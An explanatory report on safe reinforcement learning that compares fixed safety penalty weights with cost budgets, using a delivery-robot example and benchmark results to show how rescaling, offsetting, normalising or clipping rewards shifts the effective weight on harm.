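# Why safety penalty weights stop working when rewards or tasks change, and how cost budgets compare

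## Rewards, costs, penalty weights and cost budgets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score for the result, and over many attempts learns to favour actions that score higher. Engineers have used this method to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. An agent that learns only from a score can cause harm while raising it. For example, a delivery robot may learn to push through a crowd because the shortest route runs that way.

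Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to prevent such results. One common method subtracts a penalty for harm from the score, so the designer must decide how many points to subtract for each unit of harm. Another common method sets a limit on harm and looks for the highest score within that limit, so the designer must decide how much harm is acceptable. The designer usually makes this decision before training starts, and the rewards or the task may change afterwards.

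### Policies, returns and advantages

An agent's policy (π) is its rule for picking actions. In a given situation, the policy may always pick the same action or draw from several with set probabilities. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. An episode is one run from start to finish.

At each step the agent receives a reward, and the total over an episode is the return. OpenAI's tutorial *Part 1* describes two ways to calculate it. One sums the rewards over a fixed number of steps. The other sums them over infinitely many steps, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less and the total stays finite. The environment and the policy can both be random, so two episodes under the same policy can have different returns. Policies are therefore judged by their expected return,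 the average over all the episodes the policy could produce. When calculated from rewards, it is called the reward return, J_R.

Cost works like reward, except that it measures harm. At each step the environment outputs a second number, for instance 1 if the robot touches a person and 0 otherwise. The cost return, J_C, is the expected total of these numbers over an episode. The cost signal stays separate from the reward signal until someone chooses how to combine them.

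Training algorithms rarely compare whole policies. They raise or lower the probability of single actions, and for this they use the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy, and V(s) is the expected return if it follows its policy from s onward. A positive reward advantage (A_R) is a reason to take the action more often, while a positive cost advantage (A_C) is a reason to take it less often. With a penalty weight λ, the algorithm updates the policy using A_R − λA_C.

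Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, gives a small example with a drone that provides network coverage, where the cost is slow service and λ = 4. Flying to a busy spot at high power has a reward advantage of 5.2 and a cost advantage of 1.4, which comes to 5.2 − 4 × 1.4 = −0.4. Hovering with a moderate allocation has 2.8 and 0.2, or 2.0 after the penalty. Flying to the charger has only 0.7, but its cost advantage is −0.5, because it is safer than average, and it ends up at 2.7. On reward alone the busy spot comes first, and after the penalty it comes last. (Bista's controller picks the hover and keeps the charger as a fallback, so the ranking does not settle everything in that design.)

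### Two ways to state the problem

Suppose a delivery robot can choose among four complete policies for its daily round. The reward return is the points it earns for deliveries, and the cost return is the number of contacts it has with people.

| Option | Reward return (J_R) | Contacts (J_C) | Score at λ = 6 | Within a budget of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 40 | No |
| B | 80 | 4 | 56 | Yes |
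| C | 50 | 1 | 44 | Yes |
| D (stay home) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The first formulation uses a fixed penalty weight:

maximise J_R − λJ_C

With λ = 6, each contact takes 6 points off the score. Option A falls from 100 to 40, B from 80 to 56 and C from 50 to 44, so B scores highest.

The second formulation uses a cost budget, d:

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

With d = 4, option A is not allowed because its 10 contacts exceed the budget. Of the remaining options, B has the highest reward return, so B is again the best choice.

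The budgeted problem is formally called a constrained Markov decision process. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it the de facto standard for constrained learning and credit it to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. It can include several costs, each with its own limit, such as one for collisions and one for damaged goods. The limit usually applies to the average, so a budget of 4 contacts permits a policy that makes no contacts in half of its rounds and 8 in the other half. Researchers who care about rare disasters use variants that limit the probability of a bad episode or the average cost of the worst ones.

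Both formulations select B for the robot. The budget rules out A regardless of its reward, while the penalty keeps A as an option and subtracts 60 points from its reward, which happens to be enough to make B score higher. The agreement therefore depends on 6 being a suitable weight for these rewards. If the operator doubled the points for every delivery, or sent the robot to a busier district, would a weight of 6 or a budget of 4 still select B?

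### Why a fixed weight is hard to choose

Even when the rewards and task stay the same, someone has to find the right penalty weight, which here is λ = 6. With λ = 2, the four policies score 80, 72, 48 and 0, so the best is A, which makes 10 contacts. With λ = 60, they score −500, −160, −10 and 0, so the best policy is to stay home. Ray and colleagues describe the same two failures in real training, where too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour and too severe a penalty may leave the agent unable to learn anything.

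The choice is harder in practice than in the table, because the designer doesn't have the options listed in advance and each row would take a long training run to produce. The designer knows what behaviour is acceptable ("no more than 4 contacts") but has no formula for turning this into a weight, and can check a proposed weight only by training an agent on it. A budget lets the designer state the requirement directly.

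OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post accompanying the paper, explains the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine at the start and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can be profitable. With a cost budget, the designer instead fixes the acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

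Penalties and budgets also differ in how they treat harm that is already low. Ray and colleagues argue that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, past which less cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A budget marks this point, whereas a penalty keeps favoring reductions past it. At λ = 12 the robot's scores are −20, 32, 38 and 0, so C scores highest, and the robot gives up 30 points of reward to avoid three contacts that its operator had been willing to accept. Whether this is a fault depends on the harm. Many operators would want the robot to keep avoiding contacts with people even below the limit, and only the penalty gives it a reason to do so.

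Ray and colleagues also claim that constraints solve the problem of keeping the agent safe while it is still learning, which a fixed weight does nothing to address. But they acknowledge that the formal problem describes which policies are acceptable and does not provide a way to stay among them during training. Bista warns that the most common solution method can break the budget while it is still adjusting.

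A budget also depends on a good cost signal. If the robot's sensors miss light contacts, a limit of 4 recorded contacts may allow many more real ones. Critics of constrained learning therefore argue that it only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that people can teach a cost function by example, as they can a reward function, and conjecture that a rule such as "do not strike a human" applies whatever the agent is building.

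### How training meets a budget

Most algorithms for the budgeted problem turn it back into a penalised one. They combine the two returns in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Here λ is a multiplier, a penalty weight that the training algorithm sets. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the task as maximizing this expression over policies and minimizing it over nonnegative values of λ.

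If a policy exceeds the budget, J_C − d is positive, and raising λ can lower the expression without limit, which rules the policy out. If a policy stays within the budget, J_C − d is zero or negative, so the lowest value any λ can give is J_R, at λ = 0. The best policy in the contest is therefore the one with the highest reward return within the budget.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reverses the two steps. It first finds the best policy for each λ, then takes the λ at which that best value is lowest. For the robot, both orders give 80, the reward return of B.

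While λ stays still, the term λd is the same for every policy and has no effect on which one wins. The policy is then solving exactly the problem from the first formulation, J_R − λJ_C. So the budget method has a penalty weight inside it, and what changes is that the algorithm, and not the designer, sets the weight. After each round of training it compares the measured cost return with the budget and applies an update, which OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, writes as:

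λ ← max(λ + η(J_C − d), 0)

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier λ changes. When the cost return is above the budget, λ rises and harm is penalized more heavily. When the cost return is below the budget, λ falls, but never below zero. Bista calls λ a learned price of breaking the constraint.

The robot shows the rule at work. Take a budget of 4, a step size of 0.5 and a starting multiplier of 0.

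1. At λ = 0 contacts are free and the robot takes A, with 10 contacts. The multiplier rises by 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3.
2. At λ = 3 the scores are 70, 68, 47 and 0. A still wins, narrowly, and the multiplier rises by 3 again.
3. At λ = 6 the robot takes B, with 4 contacts. The cost now equals the budget, and the multiplier stops moving.

If λ starts at 12 instead, the robot takes C, with 1 contact, and the multiplier falls by 1.5 to 10.5. The robot takes C again, and the multiplier falls to 9. At 9 the robot takes B, and the process stops. The two runs end with different weights, 6 and 9, but the same behaviour.

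The robot in this example jumps to the best option as soon as the multiplier changes. In real training, a neural network moves towards it in small steps while the multiplier keeps changing, so the cost can swing above and below the budget. Some designs add another delay. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the baseline algorithm SafeDQN trains a network to predict future reward minus λ times future cost, and adjusts λ at the end of each episode. A large change in λ makes all of the network's predictions out of date, and correcting them is slow. The designer also still has to choose some numbers. OmniSafe notes that people often set the starting multiplier and the step size by hand, and that the results are sensitive to both.

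### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Many experiments that compare weights with budgets run in one of two suites of simulated environments. Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, has a simple robot that moves on a flat plane (Point), a wheeled robot (Car) and a four-legged robot (Doggo). Each robot can be set to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. Eighteen environments have hazards, such as fragile vases and moving objects, and nine have none. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a route. Each step with an unsafe contact or entry has a cost of 1, whatever the source. In their own tests, Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, which permits unsafe behaviour in 2.5% of steps on average.

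Those tests also give a sense of how much reward is lost by enforcing a cost budget. The baseline was plain PPO, a widely used training algorithm, which ignored the cost signal. Averaged over the 18 environments, PPO with a multiplier reduced the excess over the budget to 2.6% of plain PPO's, but it earned only 24% of plain PPO's return. With the four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier earned almost nothing. These figures come from three random seeds per environment and hand-tuned settings, and Ray and colleagues caution against reading them as the best that each algorithm can do.

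In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite on newer simulation software. They kept the three robots and added a racing car, an ant-like walker, camera-only tasks, tasks for several agents at once, and tasks that limit a robot's speed. They ran 16 algorithms on 54 environments, and the comparisons they tabulated again used a budget of 25. The trade-off between reward and cost was far better on the speed-limited tasks than in Safety Gym. On those tasks, PPO with a multiplier cut cost by 98% and lost 45% of the reward. All the experiments were simulated, and Ji and colleagues note that the results may not carry over to physical robots.

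Neither set of benchmark runs moved a trained agent from one task to another. Ray and colleagues proposed doing this in Safety Gym, changing the task while keeping the safety requirements the same, to test whether the agent still stays within its limit.

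## What a penalty weight measures and how rescaling changes it

### A price in points per contact

A penalty weight sets how much extra reward justifies one more unit of safety cost. The delivery robot's J_R is in points and its J_C is in contacts, so λ must be in points per contact for the subtraction J_R − λJ_C to make sense. At λ = 6, the robot should accept one more contact whenever it brings in more than 6 extra points. A budget of 4 is a number of contacts and doesn't involve points.

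Ordering the four policies from safest to riskiest and calculating the extra reward from each step shows which weights lead to which behaviour.

| Step | Extra points | Extra contacts | Points per extra contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (stay home) to C | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| C to B | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| B to A | 20 | 6 | 3.33 |

A step is worth taking when the weight λ is below the rate in the last column. The robot stays home at weights above 50, chooses C between 10 and 50, B between 3.33 and 10, and A below 3.33. The working range is the interval of weights that produces the intended behaviour. If the operator wants B, that range is 3.33 to 10.

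### The optimal multiplier as a slope

Plotting the four policies with contacts on the horizontal axis and points on the vertical axis, then joining them with straight lines, gives the robot's trade-off curve. The curve shows the highest reward return at each level of cost return, and the slopes of its segments are the rates in the table. The robot can also achieve the points along a segment by alternating between policies at random. For example, a robot that flips a coin each morning to choose between A and B averages 90 points and 7 contacts.

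For a curve without corners, the link between weight and slope is exact. Write f(c) for the highest reward return at cost return c. Under a weight λ, training looks for the c that maximises f(c) − λc, and at that c the derivative is zero, so f′(c) = λ. For the maximum to fall on the budget d, the weight has to be

λ* = f′(d)

The optimal multiplier λ* is thus the slope of the trade-off curve at the budget, or roughly the number of extra points the agent could earn if its budget rose by one unit. If the agent has no use for a larger budget, the slope and λ* are both zero.

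At a corner, the slope changes abruptly, and any value between the slopes on either side is an optimal weight. B is a corner, so with a budget of 4 every weight from 3.33 to 10 is optimal. This is why the two training runs in the previous section could settle on different multipliers, 6 and 9, and still produce the same behaviour. With a budget of 7, the robot's best choice is the coin flip between A and B, and λ* is exactly 3.33. At that weight, A, B and every mixture of them have the same score, so the coin flip is only one of many choices that maximize the score. At 3.3 the robot always picks A, and at 3.4 it always picks B.

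Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, use the same relation as a bound. It holds when the budgeted problem and its Lagrangian version have the same optimal value, a condition known as strong duality. In the terms of this report's robot, it reads:

J_R(π) − J_R(best policy within budget) ≤ λ* × (the amount by which π exceeds the budget)

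No policy can gain more than λ* points for each unit of cost above the limit. Option A earns 20 points more than B by going 6 contacts over the limit, so λ* must be at least 3.33.

### Two rules for rescaling

Suppose someone multiplies every reward by a constant ρ, the reward scale factor, and leaves the weight alone. The score becomes

ρJ_R − λJ_C = ρ(J_R − (λ/ρ)J_C)

The ρ in front multiplies every policy's score equally, so it cannot change which policy scores highest. The problem is then the original one with an effective weight of λ/ρ on cost relative to reward. To restore the old behaviour, the designer has to multiply λ by ρ, so the optimal multiplier goes from λ* to ρλ*.

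Rescaling costs has the opposite effect to rescaling rewards. If every cost is b times larger, the score is J_R − λbJ_C, so the effective weight is bλ and the optimal multiplier falls to λ*/b. Suppose the robot's software used to log one contact per touch and now logs one for each control step of the touch. If each touch lasts three steps, b is 3, so the weight of 6 should become 2 and a budget of 4 should become 12. If rewards are also scaled by ρ, the optimal multiplier is ρλ*/b, so doubling both rewards and costs leaves it unchanged.

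Multiplying rewards stretches the curve vertically and makes it steeper, while multiplying costs stretches it horizontally and makes it shallower. Neither changes the policies or their order along the curve.

The robot's scores at λ = 6 show what happens when nobody adjusts the weight:

| Option | Original rewards | Rewards × 2 | Rewards × 10 | Rewards × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | **140** | **940** | −50 |
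| B | **56** | 136 | 776 | −16 |
| C | 44 | 94 | 494 | −1 |
| D (stay home) | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Effective weight | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 60 |

With rewards ten times larger, the robot goes back to A, with its 10 contacts. With rewards ten times smaller, it stays home, because the penalty for even C's single contact exceeds the reward for its deliveries. Just doubling the points for every delivery is enough to make A beat B, by 140 to 136. For the robot to keep choosing B at λ = 6, the effective weight 6/ρ must stay between 3.33 and 10, so ρ must stay between 0.6 and 1.8. With a budget of 4, the robot chooses B in all four columns.

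The jump from B to A is abrupt because the robot has only four pure policies. On a smooth trade-off curve the cost drifts instead. Take a curve with J_R = 40√J_C, whose slope at cost c is 20/√c. Setting the slope equal to the effective weight gives

J_C = 400ρ²/λ²

With λ = 10 and the original rewards, the agent settles at a cost of 4. Doubling the rewards raises the cost to 16, and halving them lowers it to 1. The cost grows with the square of the reward scale, which nobody thought of as a safety setting, and the designer sees no sudden failure as it rises.

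How far the cost moves depends on how sharply the curve bends. If the slope barely changes over a long stretch, a slight change in the weight moves the agent from one end of the stretch to the other. At a sharp corner, a wide interval of weights leads to the same policy. Rescaling multiplies both ends of a working range by the same factor, so B's range always spans a factor of three, but it may no longer contain the weight the designer chose.

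### Adding a constant to every reward

Designers also shift rewards, for instance by adding a point per step to keep the numbers positive. When every episode has the same length T, an offset of k per step adds kT to the reward return of every policy, so the ranking, the slopes and λ* stay the same. The same holds in an endless task with discounting, where the offset adds k/(1 − γ) to every return. At γ = 0.99, one extra point per step adds 100 points to the return of every policy.

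The same conclusion follows from an identity that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) derive in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. For any function f that assigns a number to each state, adding γf(s′) − f(s) to the reward for moving from state s to the next state s′ changes the discounted return by an amount that doesn't depend on the policy. A constant offset is the special case where f has the same value in every state. Achiam and colleagues connect the identity to a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that this kind of reward shaping doesn't change the optimal policy.

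Many tasks, however, end early, such as when a walking robot falls over or a game character dies. The offset then adds k times the expected episode length, which depends on the policy. Suppose the delivery robot's round ends when it finishes its deliveries, which it does sooner by barging through crowds. If it stays home, the episode lasts until a time limit of 200 steps.

| Option | Steps | Contacts | Original reward | Plus 1 per step | Minus 1 per step |
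|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 100 | 140 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 4 | 80 | 140 | 20 |
| C | 100 | 1 | 50 | 150 | −50 |
| D (stay home) | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 | −200 |

With a bonus of one point per step, staying home (D) earns the most reward and has no contacts. The robot stays home at every penalty weight, including 6, because no penalty on contacts can raise B's 140 points above D's 200. A budget of 4 doesn't help either, because D is within the budget and has the highest return. The designer can undo a change of scale by adjusting the weight, but can correct for this bonus only by removing it or making every episode the same length.

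Deducting one point per step rewards speed. At λ = 6 the scores become 0 for A, −4 for B, −56 for C and −200 for D, so the robot again chooses A and barges through crowds. The budget still excludes A, and B remains the best of the other three. But if the robot also had a hasty policy with four contacts and fewer deliveries, a large enough deduction would make it prefer that policy to B even under the budget.

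Some safety benchmarks make early endings part of the task. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) is a set of tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom. In one task, the agent has to get to the bottom of a cave without hurting itself. Episodes last up to 2,100 steps, but in the strict version the first damaging fall ends the episode. Plain PPO learned to jump off the edge and earned about 38 points before the episode ended. Adding 0.02 points per step to the reward would give 42 points to an agent that stood still at the top for the whole episode, so even a small constant could make standing still better than jumping.

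### How sharply trained agents respond

A neural network that learns by trial and error may not find the best policy for a given penalty weight, so the weight's effect has to be measured in actual training. Achiam and colleagues did this with simulated robots. In their Circle task, a robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay inside a safe region smaller than the circle's radius. It incurs a cost of 1 whenever it is in an unsafe state, plus a learned estimate of how likely it is to enter one soon. They compared their constrained method with fixed penalties at weights of 1, 5 and 50, trained with TRPO, a standard algorithm that does not enforce safety constraints.

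With the four-legged robot Ant, agents trained with a weight of 1 maximised reward and ran up massive costs. Agents trained with a weight of 5 kept their costs to a minimum and never learned to earn any reward. By the rescaling rule, raising the weight from 1 to 5 is the same as keeping it at 1 and dividing every reward by 5. A new unit of distance or a rewritten reward function could easily cause such a change. Achiam and colleagues tried nothing between 1 and 5, so their experiment doesn't show how wide the working range is.

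The outcome at a weight of 5 is also more than a move along the trade-off curve. An ant that can't run yet loses little reward by staying still, so a heavy penalty gives it a reason to do so before it learns how much reward running earns. Another run in the same paper is consistent with this. Its weight was a multiplier that started at zero, and the ant stayed close to its cost limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and the cost rose sharply. A weight that suits an ant that can barely move is too low for one that can run, and a fixed weight has to suit both.

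The HASARD benchmark includes a finer sweep of penalty weights. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO on the reward minus the weighted cost, using weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 on the easiest level of all six tasks. The table gives the reward and cost returns at the end of training, in that order.

| Task | Source of reward | Source of cost | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Delivering weapons | Carrying too much | 16.4 / 9.1 | 3.9 / 1.6 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
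| Volcanic Venture | Collecting items | Standing on lava | 128.6 / 92.2 | 42.3 / 19.1 | 25.9 / 6.0 | 17.6 / 2.1 |
| Remedy Rush | Collecting health items | Picking up poison | 94.9 / 50.5 | 57.0 / 23.1 | 18.3 / 6.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Collateral Damage | Shooting enemies | Harming neutral characters | 109.6 / 41.3 | 86.7 / 33.2 | 64.8 / 24.6 | 30.4 / 8.6 |
| Precipice Plunge | Descending a cave | Fall damage | 609.7 / 408.4 | 441.6 / 399.1 | 196.9 / 2.3 | 203.5 / 1.2 |
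| Detonator's Dilemma | Blowing up barrels | Harming creatures or itself | 35.3 / 13.3 | 27.9 / 10.3 | 18.4 / 6.4 | 0.6 / 0.2 |

In Remedy Rush, a twentyfold range of weights takes the agent from picking up 50 poisonous items to picking up nothing at all, with a fairly steady slide in between. Precipice Plunge has a cliff. Between 0.5 and 1 the cost falls from 399 to about 2, and a further doubling of the weight barely changes either number. The cave has two quite different ways down, a leap and a staircase, and the figures suggest that the agent switches from one to the other somewhere in that gap, much as the delivery robot switches between A and B. (The same weight also means different things in different tasks: at 2, the agent in Collateral Damage still does useful work.)

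The benchmark's designers set the reward in Precipice Plunge at 0.05 points per unit of depth. Had they chosen 0.1, every reward would be twice as large, and a cost scale of 1 would have an effective weight of 0.5. If training responded to the rescaled rewards as the rule predicts, the agent would again take about 400 points of fall damage. Tomilin and colleagues describe their choice of a cost scale of 1 for the main experiments as arbitrary.

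These runs also depart from the theory, which matters for anyone reading a weight as a slope. On reward minus cost, the objective at a weight of 1, the Remedy Rush agent trained at 0.1 scores about 44 and the agent trained at 1 scores about 12. The second agent therefore did worse at its own objective than an agent trained on a different one, and the same is true in the other five tasks. This could not happen if the heavier weight had only moved the agent to a safer point on the best available trade-off curve. It seems more likely that the larger penalties discouraged exploration and left the agents with timid policies, like the ant at a weight of 5. These comparisons are uncertain because the sweep may not report rewards in the units used for training. The agent at 0.1 earned 94.9 in Remedy Rush, whereas plain PPO, without a penalty, earned only 50.8 in the benchmark's main results.

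Wolf and colleagues tested the rule for rescaling costs more directly. They trained an agent to spread its visits as evenly as possible over a small grid with four holes in the middle. In place of a reward, the agent maximized the entropy of its visits, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Each visit to a hole cost 50, every other step cost −0.001, and the total had to stay at or below zero. They tried penalty parameters from 0.0005 to 0.01. When they lowered the cost of a hole to 2, they needed a larger parameter to get similar results. The values they tried this time, from 0.013 to 0.25, were about 25 times the earlier ones, the same factor by which the cost of a hole had shrunk. They conclude that the parameter should vary inversely with the scale of the cost.

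This agrees in direction with the λ*/b rule, but the factor of 25 was a value they chose to try, not a measured optimum. Their penalty is the square of the excess over the limit. When the cost of a hole falls by a factor of 25, the penalty for a given large excess of hole visits falls by a factor of roughly 625, so an exact correction would have to be far larger. They also left the −0.001 for ordinary steps unchanged, which loosened the limit. The agent could spend about one step in 50,000 in a hole at a cost of 50, and about one in 2,000 at a cost of 2.

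The same paper contains evidence that a penalty need not be so delicate. Once the parameter was large enough to enforce the limit, the final entropy hardly changed as Wolf and colleagues raised it by several orders of magnitude. The main price was time: training converged after about 2,200 epochs at 0.005 and after about 10,000 at 100. The difference from the Ant experiment lies in what the penalty applies to. Wolf and colleagues penalise only the cost above a limit. Applied to the delivery robot in its simplest, unsquared form, this gives the score

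J_R − β × max(J_C − 4, 0)

where β is the penalty parameter. Options B, C and D keep their full rewards of 80, 50 and 0, and A gets 100 − 6β. Now B wins at every β above 3.33, with no upper end to the range. For this unsquared form, Wolf and colleagues prove a general version under strong duality: if β exceeds λ* and a policy's penalised score is within ε of the best achievable, its cost exceeds the limit by at most ε/(β − λ*).

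A designer who uses this penalty can therefore set the weight too high and lose mainly training time, at least in the settings that Wolf and colleagues tried. But the designer has to supply a cost limit as well as a weight, so the method's robustness comes from the budget. The lower end of the range also still depends on the rewards. If every delivery is worth ten times as much, β has to exceed 33.3, and a β of 20, which was comfortably safe before, will let the robot choose A.

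### The same problem with randomness in place of harm

The same difficulty came up in 2018 with soft actor-critic, a popular training algorithm, in a quantity unrelated to safety. The algorithm gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, so that it keeps trying new actions. The agent maximises the reward return plus α times the entropy of the policy. The factor α, known as the temperature, is an exchange rate in points per unit of entropy, and multiplying all rewards by ρ has the same effect on the best policy as dividing α by ρ. If episodes can end early, a bonus that is positive at each step also rewards the agent for prolonging them, as the extra point per step did for the delivery robot.

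The original paper, *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), reports a sweep of reward scales on a simulated four-legged robot. With small rewards, the policy chose its actions almost uniformly at random and failed to exploit the reward signal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that if the temperature is instead too low for the rewards, the policy becomes nearly deterministic and loses the benefit of the entropy bonus. *Soft Actor-Critic* reports that reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning, but that the best value varied between environments, and recommends tuning it separately for each task.

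A follow-up later that year, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), gave up on finding a good fixed temperature. Its authors point out that the entropy can change unpredictably from task to task, and also during a single training run as the policy gets better. They therefore reformulated the problem: maximise the expected return, subject to the condition that the average entropy stays above a minimum. The temperature becomes the multiplier for this condition, and training adjusts it after the fashion of

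α ← α − η(H(π) − H_target)

where H(π) is the policy's current entropy and H_target is the minimum. This is the update for λ from the previous section with the sign reversed, because entropy has a floor and cost has a ceiling: α rises when the policy is too predictable and falls when it is more random than necessary.

The authors write that this change "largely eliminates the need for per-task hyperparameter tuning", and they tested the method on simulated benchmarks, a walking four-legged robot and a robotic hand. This is their own assessment, but modern versions of soft actor-critic usually tune the temperature this way, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Someone still has to choose the target, and the textbook suggests a more conservative one, or an additional safety layer, where safety is critical.

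Entropy is easier to control than harm, though, because the algorithm can estimate entropy from the policy's own action probabilities at every step. It learns the cost return only by running episodes and counting what went wrong. Temporary errors are also less serious for entropy, since falling slightly short of the target only reduces exploration a little, while exceeding a robot's cost budget can mean that it bumps into people.

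## Normalising and clipping rewards during training

A reward scale can change without anyone editing the reward function. To help the neural networks learn, most deep reinforcement learning software rescales rewards automatically and updates the scale many times during a training run. Depending on where the penalty enters the calculation, this can also change how much the penalty counts relative to reward.

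### Why training software rescales rewards

Most of these algorithms train a second neural network, the value network, to estimate V, the expected return they need to calculate advantages. A new value network predicts numbers near zero, so if the true returns are around 1, its squared error is also around 1. Multiplying every reward by 100 raises the squared error to about 10,000, and a learning rate that suited the original rewards can then be far too high. Very small rewards cause the same problem as in soft actor-critic, where the bonus for random behaviour outweighs them.

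In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), reward scaling more than doubled PPO's average reward on Humanoid, Walker and Hopper, three tasks in which a simulated body learns to move on legs. The paper hypothesises that scaling brings the rewards to about the size of the value network's first predictions. Without scaling, the rewards dominate the advantage estimates and the predictions have little effect on them.

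Normalisation also saves designers from searching for a new learning rate each time they train the same algorithm on a different video game, because scores may be in the single digits in one game and in the hundreds of thousands in another.

### Dividing by a running standard deviation

The most common scheme for PPO works in three steps:

1. At each time step, the software updates a discounted running total of the rewards, G ← γG + r, and resets it to zero when an episode ends.
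2. It updates an estimate of the standard deviation, σ, of all the totals it has seen since training began.
3. It divides the new reward by σ before passing it to the learning algorithm.

The software normally leaves the mean alone, because a constant offset can change the best policy when episodes end early.

The value of σ depends on the agent's behaviour. Early in training, an agent that earns almost nothing produces totals close to zero, so σ is small. As the agent learns to earn rewards, the totals grow and spread out, and σ rises. Because the estimate covers the whole run, it lags behind the agent's current behaviour.

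### Whether the penalty comes before or after the division

The software can combine the reward r and the cost c of a step in several ways:

| Order of operations | Signal the agent learns from | Effective weight on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the penalty, then divide | (r − λc)/σ | λ |
| Divide the reward only, then subtract the penalty | r/σ − λc | λσ |
| Divide reward and cost by their own σ, then subtract | r/σ_R − λc/σ_C | λσ_R/σ_C |

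When the penalty is subtracted before normalising, the division shrinks reward and penalty equally, so their relative weight stays at λ. Their size relative to the other terms in the objective does change. For example, an entropy bonus of weight α follows the same rule as the temperature in soft actor-critic, so dividing the rewards by σ makes it worth ασ points per unit of entropy. If α is 0.01 and σ rises from 5 to 40, the bonus rises from 0.05 to 0.4 points per unit. Likewise, the weight β of a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, becomes βσ. A robot that acts more randomly near people may bump into them more often, so the number of contacts can change even though the penalty for each contact has not.

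A larger λ also raises σ, because it makes the combined signal more variable, and this shrinks the reward term along with everything else. With several costs, changing the weight on one therefore changes how strongly all the others affect the policy. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this problem for normalisation within groups of sampled answers.

The second row of the table is the dangerous one for a fixed weight. Since r/σ − λc equals (r − λσc)/σ, the agent behaves as if the weight were λσ, and this number moves whenever σ does. The delivery robot's scores at λ = 1 show the drift:

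| Option | σ = 2 | σ = 5 | σ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **40** | 10 | −7.5 |
| B | 36 | **12** | −2 |
| C | 24 | 9 | **0.25** |
| D (stay home) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ at 1, the effective weight is σ, so the robot's switching points of 3.33, 10 and 50 apply to σ. A designer who checked the robot when σ was 5 would have seen it choose B, with 4 contacts. Later in the same run, with σ at 40 and λ still at 1, the robot chooses C and gives up 30 points of reward.

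The drift can also make the robot switch back and forth between B and C, because its choice changes σ. Suppose σ always settles at 15% of the robot's current reward return. Under B, σ is 12, and at that effective weight C scores higher, so the robot switches to C. Under C, σ falls to 7.5, B scores higher, and the robot switches back. A slow running average would damp the swings, but it would also pull the effective weight towards 10, where B and C have the same score.

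If only the reward is divided by σ, the robot's choice no longer depends on whether the operator counts in points or tenths of a point. Multiplying every reward by ρ also multiplies σ by ρ, so the normalised reward stays the same. However, λ is now measured in standard deviations per contact instead of points per contact. If the robot moves to a district where the same contacts come with twice the earnings, the penalty for each contact, measured in points, also doubles.

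When the software also divides costs by their standard deviation, the effective penalty weight depends on how safe the agent already is. If an unsafe step has a cost of 1, any other step has a cost of 0, and 2.5% of steps are unsafe, the standard deviation of the cost per step is 0.156. If the agent improves until only 0.25% of steps are unsafe, the standard deviation falls to 0.050, so each unsafe step counts about three times as much as before. The designer may welcome this change but didn't choose it, and the effective weight falls again if the agent becomes less safe.

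### Clipping

Clipping replaces any value outside an interval with the nearest end of the interval. DeepMind's early Atari agents clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, which let one set of training settings work across many games. It also removed information about the size of rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet earns 10 points and eating a ghost earns at least 200, but after clipping each earns 1.

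The same thing happens to harm if the designer subtracts the penalty before clipping. Suppose each of the robot's deliveries is worth 5 points, λ is 6, and the cost signal now records severity, from 1 for a slight bump to 10 for knocking someone over.

| What happens in one step | Reward minus penalty | After clipping to [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 5 | 1 |
| Slight bump | −6 | −1 |
| Knocking someone over | −60 | −1 |
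| Bump during a delivery | −1 | −1 |

Clipping reduces the number of deliveries needed to offset the penalty for knocking someone over from 12 to one. Raising the penalty weight doesn't help, because a bump at λ = 60 is still clipped to −1. Penalties do add up when harm lasts for several steps, so clipping removes less of the total penalty if the cost signal logs every step of a contact than if it logs each contact once at its full severity.

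Clipping the rewards first and then subtracting the penalty preserves the difference between a bump and a serious accident. But it cuts the reward for each delivery from 5 points to 1, which has the same effect as dividing every reward by 5. The weight of 6 then acts like a weight of 30, and the robot moves from B to C.

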